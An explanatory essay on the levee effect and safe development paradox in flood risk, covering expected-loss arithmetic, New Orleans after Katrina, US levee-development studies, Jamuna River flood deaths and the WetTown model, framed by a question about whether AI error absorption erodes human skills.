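# The levee effect and the wildfire suppression paradox, and whether AI that absorbs errors repeats them

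## How preventing small losses could cause large ones

The levee effect is the tendency of flood protection to make floods that exceed it more damaging. A levee is a bank of earth or concrete that keeps a river off the land beside it. Land that floods less often is more attractive, so people build on it, and after some decades few residents have seen it flood. If the river then tops the levee or breaks through, it reaches more houses than it would have before the levee was built, and the people living in them are less prepared.

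*An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) lists "levee effect", "safe development paradox" and "safety dilemma" as names for this. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022) treats the three as one process, but it helps to distinguish the first two. The safe development paradox is the broader claim that measures that make hazardous land safer, whether walls or building codes, encourage development that raises potential losses. The levee effect is the flood-protection case.

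Putting out forest fires now lets fuel accumulate, which makes later fires harder to put out. This finding is called the fire suppression paradox. Breen and colleagues mention it as a parallel to the flood case, along with stronger buildings in earthquake zones and larger dams against avalanches.

AI systems now do something similar with mistakes. A coding assistant repairs a bug before the programmer has seen the program fail, or a checking tool corrects a figure before the report goes to the client. This is error absorption, in which a system corrects a mistake before the people responsible meet its consequences. Many of the mistakes it corrects would have been small failures, meaning mistakes or losses that somebody notices, survives and could learn from. The worry is that people and institutions spared small failures will do worse when a large one arrives. *The enrichment paradox* (Park,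 Kim and Han, 2026) models this worry mathematically and finds that occasional AI failures leave human ability 2.7 times higher. Whether floods and fires give any reason to believe this worry depends on exactly what went wrong in those cases, which takes a few definitions to explain.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines risk as a potential loss "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". A hazard is a process that may cause harm, such as a flood. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* also counts human activities as hazards, which matters when the subject is software. Exposure is the people and property that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms them when it arrives. Capacity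 is roughly the means people have of coping, and for most purposes it can be grouped with vulnerability.

Flood risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An empty floodplain has a flood hazard but no risk, because nothing there is exposed. A house on stilts is as exposed as its neighbour on a slab but much less vulnerable. A levee directly reduces only the hazard, by making floods rarer on the land behind it. The levee effect is the claim that exposure and vulnerability then increase in response.

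Hydrologists describe flood hazard by return period, the average interval between floods of at least a given size. A 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any year. The name misleads people into expecting a century between such floods. The chance of avoiding one for thirty years is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the same figure for the life of a 30-year mortgage. Intervals also vary widely. On the Embarras River in Illinois, floods above the 10-year level came 4 to 28 years apart.

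The 1% figure is a rough estimate from old river records. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS puts the 100-year flood between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, which corresponds to a river level between 20.6 and 22.85 feet at the gauge. Engineers who build to the middle of that range may be providing less protection than they think. The true value can also change. USGS's *100 year flood* explains that dams and urban development upstream affect how often a river reaches a given height.

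A levee of any height leaves some risk, chiefly from floods larger than the engineers designed for. UNDRR calls this residual risk, the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place, and adds that societies must maintain emergency response and recovery capacities for it. The levee effect concerns this residual risk, which can grow even while protection reduces the total risk.

### A plain worth $100 million

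Expected loss is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. Suppose a floodplain holds $100m of property, and a 1-in-10-year flood destroys 20% of it. The flood costs $20m and has a 10% chance each year, so the expected loss is $2m a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every flood except a 1-in-100-year flood, which is deeper and destroys 60% of the property it reaches.

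| Situation | Property | Yearly chance of flood | Loss when it comes | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $100m | 10% | $20m | $2m |
| Levee, same property | $100m | 1% | $60m | $0.6m |
| Levee, property doubles | $200m | 1% | $120m | $1.2m |
| Levee, property more than triples | $333m | 1% | $200m | $2m |

With property at $200m, a flood costs $120m when it comes, six times what the town was used to. Yet the town loses less per year on average than it did without the levee. Because the levee made floods ten times rarer, each flood has to become more than ten times as costly before the town is worse off on average. Expected annual loss passes the original $2m only when property passes about $333m.

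The example omits the possibility that the 100-year flood could have struck before the levee was built, destroying $60m of property. Including it makes the levee look better. If nine in ten of the old damaging floods were the smaller kind and one in ten the larger, the original expected loss was $2.4m a year, and property would have to grow beyond $400m before the expected loss with the levee exceeded that. Only part of the jump from $20m to $120m comes from new building. The increase from $20m to $60m comes from the larger flood, and the increase from $60m to $120m is the levee effect, assuming the town would have stayed at $100m without a levee. If property would have doubled anyway, the unprotected town would now be losing $4m a year to the 10-year flood alone, and the levee prevents most of that loss.

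The claim that protection makes the worst loss larger is different from the claim that it does net harm, which is much harder to establish. A photograph of a flooded suburb behind a broken levee supports the first claim. Showing net harm requires counting the floods the levee prevented, estimating what people would have built without it, and weighing the result against the cost of the levee and the value of using the land. Anyone who presents a case as a levee effect, in rivers or elsewhere, should state which claim it supports.

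The first claim can still matter by itself. Ten floods of $20m and one flood of $200m count equally in expected loss, but the single flood may do a town more harm. The town can borrow and rebuild after each of the ten, whereas the single flood might bankrupt the insurer or drive residents away for good. Anyone who relies on this argument has to defend the extra premise about how badly large losses hurt. The distinction between average and extreme losses also appears in writing about AI. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) simulates a firm in which AI cuts average errors by 38% but raises the worst quarterly losses by 56%, because staff who defer to one system make the same mistakes at the same time. The inputs are Hatmi's assumptions, so the figures illustrate that averages and extremes can move in opposite directions but are not evidence about actual firms.

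### Four mechanisms

The worst loss could grow, or seem to grow, in at least four ways. These need different remedies, and a case of one may not be evidence of the others.

**More is placed at risk.** Exposure grows, as in the doubling from $100m to $200m. Di Baldassarre and colleagues report that many studies find higher protection attracts settlement and high-value assets. This effect is always hard to isolate because towns also grow for other reasons. Breen and colleagues argue against attributing all coastal building to general growth, because if rising population alone drove it, new settlements would follow the same spatial pattern as the old. With AI, the equivalent would be an organisation handing over more consequential work because the routine work went well.

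**People who rarely experience floods forget how to prepare for them.** Residents who are flooded repeatedly move the boiler upstairs and learn which road stays dry, so later floods cause smaller losses. Researchers call this the adaptation effect. A levee gives residents fewer chances to learn. On the open plain, a household has only about a 4% chance of going thirty years without a 10-year flood. Behind the levee, its chance of going thirty years with no flood at all is 74%. If residents neglect precautions and the share of property destroyed rises from 60% to 80%, the flood on the $200m plain costs $160m instead of $120m, and the expected loss rises to $1.6m a year even if nothing new is built. For people who work with AI, the matching worry is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A separate problem is that beginners may never acquire the ability.

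**A hazard accumulates.** Small events can use up what feeds a large one, so preventing them lets it build up, as fuel does in a forest where crews put out every fire. Levees mostly lack this mechanism because the floodwater they turn aside runs downstream and doesn't add to the next flood, although Breen and colleagues note that defences can alter how a river delta develops and so change the hazard over time. People who say that small failures "release pressure" probably have this mechanism most in mind, and it requires a stock of something that grows. In software, that stock might be undiscovered faults accumulating in code that nobody has had reason to read.

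**Only the extreme events get through.** A levee stops small floods but fails against large ones, so only large floods reach the town. On the unchanged $100m plain, the average damaging flood cost $24m before the levee (counting both sizes) and costs $60m after it, even though nobody has built more or forgotten the risk and no flood has become worse. The corresponding term in wildfire research is suppression bias. This effect is easy to mistake for harm, because recorded disasters become more severe on average even when protection does only good. It can do damage indirectly by making it easier for people to forget the risk, and the first flood a resident experiences may then be the worst in a century.

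### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Two older ideas are similar to these mechanisms, and discussions of levees often conflate them. Moral hazard is when someone takes more risk because someone else would bear the losses, as when a developer builds on low ground expecting the government to pay for rebuilding. Risk compensation is when people act less carefully because they feel safer, as when a driver follows other cars more closely after fitting better brakes.

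The levee effect can occur even when builders are well informed and uninsured. The levee cuts the expected yearly loss on $100 of property on the plain from $2 to 60 cents. A builder who knows both numbers and will pay for every loss personally has a good reason to build there, and a stronger one than before the levee. Thousands of such builders would still double what the 100-year flood destroys. Making people pay the full price of their risk cures moral hazard, but it would not deter these builders, and it is not obvious that anyone should want it to.

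When a public fund pays for flood losses, the developer's own expected loss is close to zero regardless of the flood risk, so building can continue well past the point where flood losses exceed the benefit of using the land. This makes net harm more likely, so it matters in each case who paid for the losses.

Risk compensation overlaps with reduced preparedness, since Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe studies in which flood defences make people complacent. Forgetting is a different process, because people can be afraid of an emergency and still be out of practice at handling it. Telling them about the danger might correct a false feeling of safety, but it will not restore their skills.

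### What Gilbert White argued in 1945

Writers on the levee effect usually trace the idea to Gilbert White, an American geographer who worked in federal planning offices in Washington from 1934 to 1942. White completed his doctoral thesis, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, in 1942, and it was published in 1945. *Reflections on Gilbert F. White* (Cutter, Platt and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a challenge to the United States' reliance on dams, levees and similar works. Its best-known sentence, quoted in *Gilbert F. White* (Kates, 2011), says that "floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man". White then blamed the high annual flood losses on human encroachment on floodplains.

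That claim concerns exposure and yearly totals, not the single worst flood. It covers building on floodplains in general, whether or not a levee encouraged it. The stronger claim, that flood-control structures can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them, appears in the introduction to Reuss (1993), *Water Resources People and Issues*, as a summary of White's work. The 1993 publication is an interview with White that a historian at the US Army Corps of Engineers recorded in 1985.

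White thought federal planners had considered too few alternatives for dealing with floods, but did not want levees abolished or argue that they do net harm. The thesis set out eight kinds of adjustment, one of which covered levees, channel improvements and reservoirs. The others were raising the land, managing land upstream to slow the flow, emergency measures and evacuation, making buildings less exposed, keeping floodplains for uses that suffer little damage, relief for victims, and insurance. Among White's examples of wise adjustment, Kates quotes a description of New Orleans citizens going about their business behind a levee, with the flood crest high above the streets. When Reuss asked for the thesis's most significant finding, White named the principle of considering all the alternatives open to society and estimating the good and bad consequences of each.

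## American levees: New Orleans and the national record

New Orleans, which White offered as an example of wise adjustment, has since become the usual example of the levee effect. On 29 August 2005 Hurricane Katrina drove water from the Gulf of Mexico over and through the city's defences, and about 80% of the city flooded. The levee in White's example faced the Mississippi, but the water in 2005 came in by the city's canals. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, trace the scale of the loss to three centuries of small improvements in safety, which encouraged the city to build on more low ground. That explanation is difficult to test in New Orleans because some of the floodwalls were also defective, and a wall that breaks too soon floods the houses behind it whether or not the levees encouraged people to build there.

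### From Betsy to Katrina

The oldest parts of New Orleans stand on a natural levee, a strip of higher ground that the Mississippi built from silt. Kates and colleagues count 27 major river or hurricane disasters in the city's first 288 years, about one every 11 years. After each one the city rebuilt, often over a larger area, and engineers based the height of the new levees on the last storm. From about 1900 a municipal drainage system dried out the mucky ground to the north, and suburbs spread towards Lake Pontchartrain, a shallow tidal lake connected to the Gulf. Hurricanes hit those suburbs in 1915 and 1947.

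In 1962 the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds large flood works, finished a plan to protect New Orleans from hurricane surges with floodgates across the passes into Lake Pontchartrain and levees and floodwalls around the city. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) reconstructs what happened to the plan from fifty years of documents. Hurricane Betsy displaced more than 300,000 people in September 1965, and Congress authorised the plan seven weeks later. The Corps designed the project to withstand the most severe storm it considered reasonably characteristic of the coast, which it expected once in 200 to 300 years. *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, equates that storm with a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane.

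The enlarged levee system doubled the protected area, and between 1965 and 2000 builders filled much of it with public housing and new suburbs. Yet the city itself lost 30% of its residents between 1960 and July 2005, while the population of neighbouring Jefferson Parish (a parish is Louisiana's version of a county) more than doubled. *Analysis of the New Orleans, Louisiana, Housing Market* (1967), from the federal housing department (HUD), implies that in 1960 the city had about 626,000 people and Jefferson about 209,000. Demographia's *Post Hurricane Katrina Population Estimates* gives 437,000 and 449,000 for July 2005. Kates and colleagues describe better-off families moving to the new suburbs and poorer ones staying in the core, generally on its lowest land.

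Suburbs also grew outside the ring of levees. St. Tammany Parish, on the north shore of the lake, went from roughly 36,000 people to 218,000 over the same years. Many families would probably have left the old city whatever the Corps did, but the levees and pumps may have determined how many of them settled on drained marsh.

### The 79% that did not yet exist

The Corps justified the project by comparing its cost with the damage it would prevent, which early studies valued at $53.2m a year. According to GAO's *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana* (1976), only 21% of the property in that calculation was already standing, and the other 79% was future development.

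Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic loss by trying to make hazardous areas safer. Part of the evidence is the 79%, which Burby describes, in a passage quoted in Beatley's *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina* (2009), as "new development that would now be feasible with the added protection". On this reading, the project's claimed benefits included protecting houses that would not have been in danger without it. Burby also describes a "local government paradox", in which city governments facilitate dangerous building even though their own citizens suffer most from it. New Orleans's last city plan before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

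GAO reports, however, that the Corps considered the future development inevitable with or without the project, except in St. Charles Parish to the west. If the Corps was right, the levees protected people who were coming anyway, and the 79% counts in the project's favour. St. Charles was the exception because almost all the benefit there came from turning some 25,000 acres of open marsh into urban land. The Corps deferred that levee indefinitely after environmentalists objected.

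A planner's forecast cannot show what the levees caused, so the 79% does not settle whether Burby or the Corps is right. The suburbs kept growing after the storms of 1915 and 1947, which supports the Corps, although local levees and a seawall helped them. Even in St. Charles, some people built without protection. Colten (2025), in *Reflections on Katrina*, describes how Hurricane Isaac flooded unprotected areas of the parish in 2012, after which residents appealed for levees that are now under construction. But much of the new land was wet, low and recently flooded, and lenders and developers probably would not have filled it as quickly without pumps and higher walls, which supports Burby. By the mid-1970s, the Corps classed two-thirds of the property as existing development in its newer estimates, which is consistent with fast building on either view. The levees very likely induced some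 of the growth, but these figures cannot show how much.

The project also reduced flood damage early on. When Hurricane Camille passed in 1969, flood conditions around New Orleans were almost the same as in Betsy, which had caused about $90m of damage. The Corps estimated that the finished part of the project, which had cost roughly $14m, prevented $91m of damage. To judge whether the levees did net harm, one has to weigh their benefits in Camille and the smaller storms after it against the losses in Katrina.

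### How the defences failed

By 2005 the project was still unfinished, forty years after Congress approved it, and its estimated cost had grown from $80m to more than $700m. Opponents of the floodgates won a court injunction in 1977, and in 1985 the Corps replaced the gates with higher levees along the lakefront. The Corps had last raised its design heights in 1968. When the National Weather Service made the standard storm more severe in 1979, the Corps did not redesign the walls, which Woolley and Shabman attribute largely to concern about cost and further delay.

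Many walls were also lower than their designers intended. The land was sinking, and in 1985 the Corps' local office decided not to adopt corrected survey benchmarks because they would have made new sections higher than old ones. Worse, its engineers measured heights from a national reference level that was lower than local sea level, thinking the two were the same.

The Corps preferred to put gates at the mouths of the canals that carry rainwater from the city into the lake, which was cheaper than building walls along the banks. The local agencies wanted the walls so that they could keep pumping during a storm, and Congress sided with them in the early 1990s. That decision exposed many more miles of wall to the surge. The Corps had also concluded from a field test that it could save money by driving the steel sheets under such walls less deeply. Woolley and Shabman found no sign that anyone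 had fully evaluated the two decisions together.

Katrina breached the system in 50 places, mostly where water poured over the top. The walls gave way before the water reached their tops at one place on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal and apparently one on the Industrial Canal. Those four breaches were clear engineering failures. They could do more damage than their share of the total suggests, because the canals run deep into the city and a single gap there could fill a whole basin.

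Kates and colleagues estimate the loss in Orleans Parish, the city proper, at $40–50bn. This consists of $20–22bn of direct property damage, $4–8bn of economic losses and $16–20bn of emergency assistance. Most of the estimated 1,570 Louisianans who died lived in New Orleans. Four months later the city had 37% of its former population.

### Bad walls or too many houses

Flood depths in New Orleans give some support to the levee effect. *Business Return in New Orleans* reports that neighbourhoods above sea level stayed dry or took one to three feet of water, while those below it, about half the metropolis, took six to twelve. Most of the twentieth-century expansion was on the low ground, so the city would have lost far less if it had stayed on its old ridges, whatever the condition of its floodwalls.

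Better engineering might also have reduced the loss, but it is uncertain by how much. Woolley and Shabman question whether the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if the Corps had built and maintained it to the original design. Their judgement makes it harder to blame everything on defective walls, though it doesn't excuse the early failure of four of them.

The loss from Katrina cannot be divided into a percentage for each cause, because the causes multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half the flooded property would not have been there without the levees, and that sound walls would have halved the damage to whatever was there. Sound walls alone would have prevented half the loss, and so would keeping the extra property out. Doing both would have prevented three-quarters, because the two halves overlap, and a quarter of the loss would have happened anyway. The flooding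 of a single house can therefore be both an engineering disaster and a planning disaster.

Because of the engineering failures, people who built in New Orleans faced a higher flood risk than advertised, unlike the builders in the earlier example, who knew the odds behind their levee and made a reasonable choice. By the early 1990s the Corps' local office knew in general terms that the finished project would fall short of the protection Congress had authorised. Woolley and Shabman found no formal warning of this to Congress or the local agencies before 2005, except in the annual budget sheets, which after 2003 included a cautious sentence about sinking land. They suggest that franker reporting might have changed decisions about land use, pumping and evacuation. Disclosure could correct excess building that follows from a hidden defect, whereas excess building that follows from real safety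 needs a different remedy.

Outside money also played a part. The federal government was to pay 70% of the construction cost, and by 1976 GAO doubted that local governments would ever pay their 30%. Emergency assistance then made up more than a third of the loss that Kates and colleagues counted. This is moral hazard, at least among local officials, and it could have led to some of the same building even if the levees themselves did not.

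There is less evidence that people in New Orleans had forgotten the danger. Newspapers and scientists had warned for years that a very large storm would come, and Colten estimates that 800,000 people left the city and its surroundings before Katrina arrived. About 100,000 stayed inside the levees, many because they had no car. Colten does think that the lessons of each storm fade before the next. This is easier to observe on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where researchers can compare protected and unprotected banks.

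### Do levees cause building?

One city cannot show what would have happened without its levees. Two research groups have looked for the answer by comparing many places.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined thousands of entries in the National Levee Database with about 70 years of annual land-use data. They treated each levee's construction year as year zero and measured how fast urban land spread before and after it, both in the floodplain behind the levee and in the surrounding counties. After construction, urban expansion accelerated more on the protected floodplains than in the counties around them. The county comparison matters because a before-and-after figure for the floodplains alone would include any general boom in development.

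The pattern is an average across counties that varied widely. Urban growth sped up after the levee in some counties, slowed in others, and in a few moved in jumps that suggest gaps in the data. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States. It also weakened over time and eventually reversed, which Ding and colleagues link to floodplain legislation and regulation. That may be right, but later levees may also have gone up around land that was already built up, where growth would have slowed even without new laws.

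Ding and colleagues interpret the acceleration as a change in how people perceived the risk. Land-use data can't show that, because well-informed builders would also build more behind a levee. The researchers acknowledge that the data measure urban area rather than flood losses, so the data cover only the exposure part of the levee effect.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, counted new houses instead of measuring urban land. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the proportional change in building in places that got a levee with the change in places that didn't. In a hypothetical case where building rose from 20 to 45 houses a year behind new levees and from 20 to 30 elsewhere, the rates would have grown by factors of 2.25 and 1.5. Since 2.25 divided by 1.5 is 1.5, the estimated effect of the levees would be a 50% increase. Their actual estimate was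 that levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. A separate analysis found that the effect had shrunk but was still present decades later.

The main difficulty for both studies is that governments put levees where they expect growth. The Corps, for example, counted on future houses to justify building the Lake Pontchartrain project. Comparing each place with its own past removes permanent differences, such as a good location on a river, and comparing it with other places removes booms that all of them share, but neither removes growth that planners expected in that particular place. If a town gets a motorway junction and a levee in the same year, the houses that follow will look like an effect of the levee. The fading that Georgic and Klaiber found would occur if a levee opened up land that then filled, but it could also occur if a local boom ended.

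A levee adds to the number of houses a flood can reach if it attracts houses that would otherwise have been built on a hill, but it probably makes houses safer if they would otherwise have been built on an unprotected part of the same floodplain. In both cases, the number of houses behind the levee rises relative to the number elsewhere.

Even so, two different methods give results in the same direction, and the economic reason for the effect is straightforward. American levees therefore seem to have usually led to some additional building, though perhaps less than Georgic and Klaiber estimate.

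A 50% increase in new building is a large effect on housing but a modest one on flood losses. Suppose that property on the $100m plain from the earlier example would have doubled to $200m without a levee. If the levee raises new building by half, property reaches $250m, and the 100-year flood destroys $150m instead of $120m. But counting both sizes of flood, the expected loss is $1.5m a year, compared with $4.8m for the smaller, unprotected town. The levee raises the worst loss by a quarter but cuts the average loss by more than two-thirds. The Netherlands has deliberately accepted roughly this trade-off. The net benefit would be smaller if the levee stopped fewer floods or cost a great deal.

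### Worse off with no new building

UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes how Nicholas Pinter, an earth scientist at the university, and colleagues estimated flood losses in Sny Island, a levee district on the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri. They modelled floods from the 2-year to the 400-year level, with and without the levees, and allowed for the chance that a levee fails. The levees prevented about $51m of damage a year, mostly to farming and some low-lying property. But they raised the risk of flood damage for up to a third of the homes behind them and 22% of the commercial buildings.

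The comparison is between the same buildings with and without levees, so new construction does not explain this result. Pinter's group attributes it to how violently levees fail. A house on fairly high ground might get a little water now and then on an open floodplain, but far more when a levee gives way. The district gains overall, but some of its residents lose, which the $51m total does not show. The total also leaves out effects on neighbouring communities, such as the town of Hannibal across the river, where the Sny levees raised the water by as much as 8 feet in the models.

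These are modelled losses for one largely agricultural district, and the share of homes worse off would differ elsewhere. Pinter still recommends levees around property that is concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets all three conditions, but Natomas, a nearby floodplain that was largely undeveloped, does not. Pinter calls its defences a "field-of-dreams levee" because they came first and billions of dollars of building followed.

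### Flood maps and insurance

The boundary on a federal flood map could in principle have the same effect as a levee. The maps mark the area that a 100-year flood would cover. Owners inside it face insurance requirements and strict building standards, while those just outside face neither. In *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, published by the Association of State Floodplain Managers, Georgina Sanchez of North Carolina State University argues that this makes it cheaper to live just beyond the boundary, near the water and apparently safe. Sanchez and colleagues overlaid development data on the flood maps of more than 2,300 counties and found that up to 24% of all development lies within 250 metres of the mapped floodplain.

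The clustering is real, but it is weak evidence that the maps caused it. People settled near rivers long before anyone mapped the floodplains, and a strip along every river in the country covers a lot of land. Growth rates are a better test. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 18% in the 250-metre strip and by between 17% and 20% in the bands farther out. If the floodplain boundary had attracted building in those years, the strip should have grown faster than the other bands. Developed land inside the mapped floodplain grew by 13%, so the maps may have discouraged some building there, as intended.

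The case that levees cause harm is stronger when it comes to insurance. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency accredits a levee, it can remove the land behind it from the mapped high-risk zone, which ends the requirement to buy flood insurance there. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, used residential tax records from eight American cities to compare protected and unprotected land before and after levee construction. The value of housing at risk rose with levee construction, and vulnerability rose too because accreditation ended the insurance requirement. Levees may be built where growth is already expected, which could explain the rise in housing value but hardly the rise in vulnerability, since that follows from the insurance rules. A household that drops its policy when the requirement ends will recover more slowly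 from the next flood, even if it remembers the last one.

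## The Jamuna River: protected and unprotected banks compared

The American studies mostly counted houses, which cannot show whether people behind a levee cope worse when it floods. Testing that requires comparing protected and unprotected people in the same flood. The Jamuna, as the lower Brahmaputra is called in Bangladesh, comes close to allowing this comparison. In the 1960s engineers built an embankment along its west bank but none along the east bank, which still floods more often.

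*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares four places along the Jamuna. Two are rural areas, one on each bank, and two are towns, Sirajganj and Gaibandha. Both towns have embankments, but Sirajganj's is stronger because engineers raised and reinforced it in the 1990s.

### More people behind the embankment

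Population density has risen on both banks since 1961, and more on the protected bank. In another pair of districts, the protected one had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was adding 22 a year, while the unprotected one had 1,100 and was adding 10. The protected district was denser to begin with, but it also grew faster in proportion, by roughly 60% over thirty years compared with 40% in the unprotected one. Sirajganj and Gaibandha grew at similar rates until the embankment was built, after which Sirajganj grew much faster.

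This fits the levee effect, but as in the United States, the cause could also run the other way, because a busier town is more likely to get a stronger embankment. Ferdous and colleagues add that migration, or a lack of anywhere else to settle, may explain part of the pattern. Still, people in both towns feel confident enough behind the embankment to invest in houses and businesses, which probably accounts for some of the growth.

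A much deadlier flood on the coast of Bangladesh shows the danger of such growth. New levees built at the village of Char Jabbar in 1964 attracted many settlers. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. Nobody knows how many of them would have lived there without the levees.

### Eight or nine deaths

In August 2017 the Jamuna reached 20.84 metres at the Bahadurabad gauge, 22 centimetres above the previous record, set in 1988. Floods that summer killed 147 people across Bangladesh. Ferdous and colleagues give death rates for their four areas. Multiplying these rates by the 2011 census populations gives the approximate number of deaths in each area.

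| Area | Protection | Population | Deaths per 100,000 | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, west bank | Embankment | 111,000 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Rural, east bank | None | 146,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger embankment | 160,000 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker embankment | 68,000 | 1 | 0.7 |

These rates probably represent three deaths on the west bank and one or two on the east bank in the rural areas, and three deaths in Sirajganj and one in Gaibandha in the towns. These numbers are very small. If everyone in the two rural areas had faced the same risk and four people had died, at least three of the deaths would have been on the west bank about 22% of the time by chance. For the towns, the same calculation puts at least three of four deaths in Sirajganj about 65% of the time, since it has more than twice as many people as Gaibandha. One more death in Gaibandha would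 have raised its rate to nearly 3 per 100,000, above Sirajganj's, and reversed the result.

Ferdous and colleagues attribute the higher death rates to the levee effect, including complacency among people who felt safe. They rule out more extensive flooding in the protected areas as the cause, because the flood covered similar shares of the land (59% in the protected areas and 55% in the unprotected ones). But a map of flooded land does not show how deep the water was or how fast it arrived, nor, as they acknowledge, how many people lived on the flooded part. If the water on the west bank came through a breach, it could have killed more people however well they had prepared, just as levee failures in Illinois do more damage to the same houses than slow flooding would. Literacy also differed between the towns, at 63% in Sirajganj and 75% in Gaibandha, with unknown effects on who survived. Ferdous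 and colleagues note that the differences in death rates are limited and urge caution. The study did not measure complacency, so even a reliable difference in death rates would not show that people had become complacent.

Protected areas also suffered less damage from ordinary floods, year after year, and their economies grew more. On the protected rural bank, 42% of people had electricity, twice the share on the unprotected bank. If the rural figures are taken at face value, the embankment led to about two extra deaths in 2017. Gaibandha town's last extreme floods were in 1988 and 2017. If such floods come about once every 29 years, the embankment would have to save only one person from an ordinary flood every thirteen years or so to offset those deaths. Ferdous and colleagues give no figures for deaths in ordinary floods, so whether it does is unknown.

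### A model of how a town forgets

In *Socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013) expressed mathematically the idea that protected people forget the danger. They simulated 2,000 years in the history of WetTown, an invented community on the banks of the WildWaters River. Their model has eight quantities that change over time.

| Symbol | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
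| W | How high the river rises above its banks | A series of peaks that the researchers supply |
| F | Share of the town that a flood destroys, from 0 to 1 | Higher water raises it and distance from the river lowers it; it is 0 if the levee holds |
| H | Height of the levees | Goes up by R after a flood, then slowly decays |
| R | Height the town adds after a flood | Depends on how far the water topped the levee; 0 if the work would cost more than the flood did or more than the town has left |
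| G | Size and wealth of the town | Grows by up to 2% a year, faster near the river; floods and levee building reduce it |
| D | Distance from the river to the middle of the town | Awareness pushes the town away and trade pulls it back; big towns move slowly |
| S | Shock of a flood | Equal to F, or to half of F if the town raises its levees afterwards |
| M | Awareness of flood risk | Jumps by S at each flood, then fades |

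The last row is the memory equation:

dM/dt = S·Δ(t) − μM

The left side is the rate at which awareness, M, changes. Δ(t) is zero except at the instant of a flood, when it makes M jump by S. The other term represents forgetting, which shrinks M at a constant proportional rate μ between floods. After T years without a flood, the town has e^(−μT) of its initial awareness. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set μ at 0.05 a year, which halves awareness in about 14 years.

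Now suppose that floods of one size arrive every T years, and have done so for long enough that awareness goes through the same cycle each time. Call awareness just before a flood M₀. The flood lifts it to M₀ + S, and T years of forgetting bring it back down to M₀:

M₀ = (M₀ + S)·e^(−μT)

Solving for M₀ gives

M₀ = S·e^(−μT) / (1 − e^(−μT))

At an illustrative μ of 0.07 a year, the town's awareness just before the next flood is about 0.48 if small floods with a shock of 0.2 come every 5 years, and about 0.02 if large floods with a shock of 0.8 come every 50 years. The shock from each large flood is four times as great, but awareness before the next one is about a twentieth as high. With the original rate of 0.05, the figures are 0.70 and 0.07, so the ratio is smaller but still large.

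Most of this contrast comes from timing. Average awareness over a whole cycle is S/(μT), which at μ = 0.07 is 0.57 for the small floods and 0.23 for the large ones. On an ordinary day, the town with small floods is only two and a half times as aware as the town with large ones. The gap is much wider just before a flood because the large flood always arrives when people have forgotten the most. Anyone who argues that small mistakes keep people ready for big ones is relying on a similar calculation.

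### What happened to WetTown

Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model with cheap, moderately expensive and unaffordable levees. When the town could never afford levees, it flooded whenever the river was high, but it settled farther away and each flood destroyed a smaller share of it. When levees were cheap, the town moved closer to the river and had few floods, some of them catastrophic. When levees were moderately expensive, the town behaved like the one without levees until about year 700, when it had become rich enough to start building them, and like the one with cheap levees from then on.

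With the same rate of forgetting, levees could do the town net good or net harm, depending on how quickly they lost height. When they lost about half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew the least of the three. When they lost about 5%, it grew the most, although its rare floods were worse and its people were less aware of the danger.

Some of these results follow closely from the researchers' assumptions. They assume that a levee raises the river by half the levee's height, because it confines the water. A 10-metre levee in WetTown therefore fails against a peak of just over 5 metres. Good evidence supports the idea that levees raise rivers, but a simpler version of the model, in Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues' *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015), used a fifth instead of a half. The researchers also assume that only a flood can raise awareness,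 citing a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas in which 90% named past floods as the main source of their awareness and only 5% mentioned official information.

Awareness in the model affects only where people settle. The middle of the town drifts towards a distance from the river of 12,000 metres multiplied by awareness (M), so an awareness of 0.1 keeps it about 1,200 metres away. WetTown doesn't include other precautions, such as moving a boiler upstairs or practising an evacuation. The model therefore describes how forgetting could increase exposure, but it can't explain why people already in the path of a flood would be more likely to drown, which the death rates on the Jamuna seemed to suggest.

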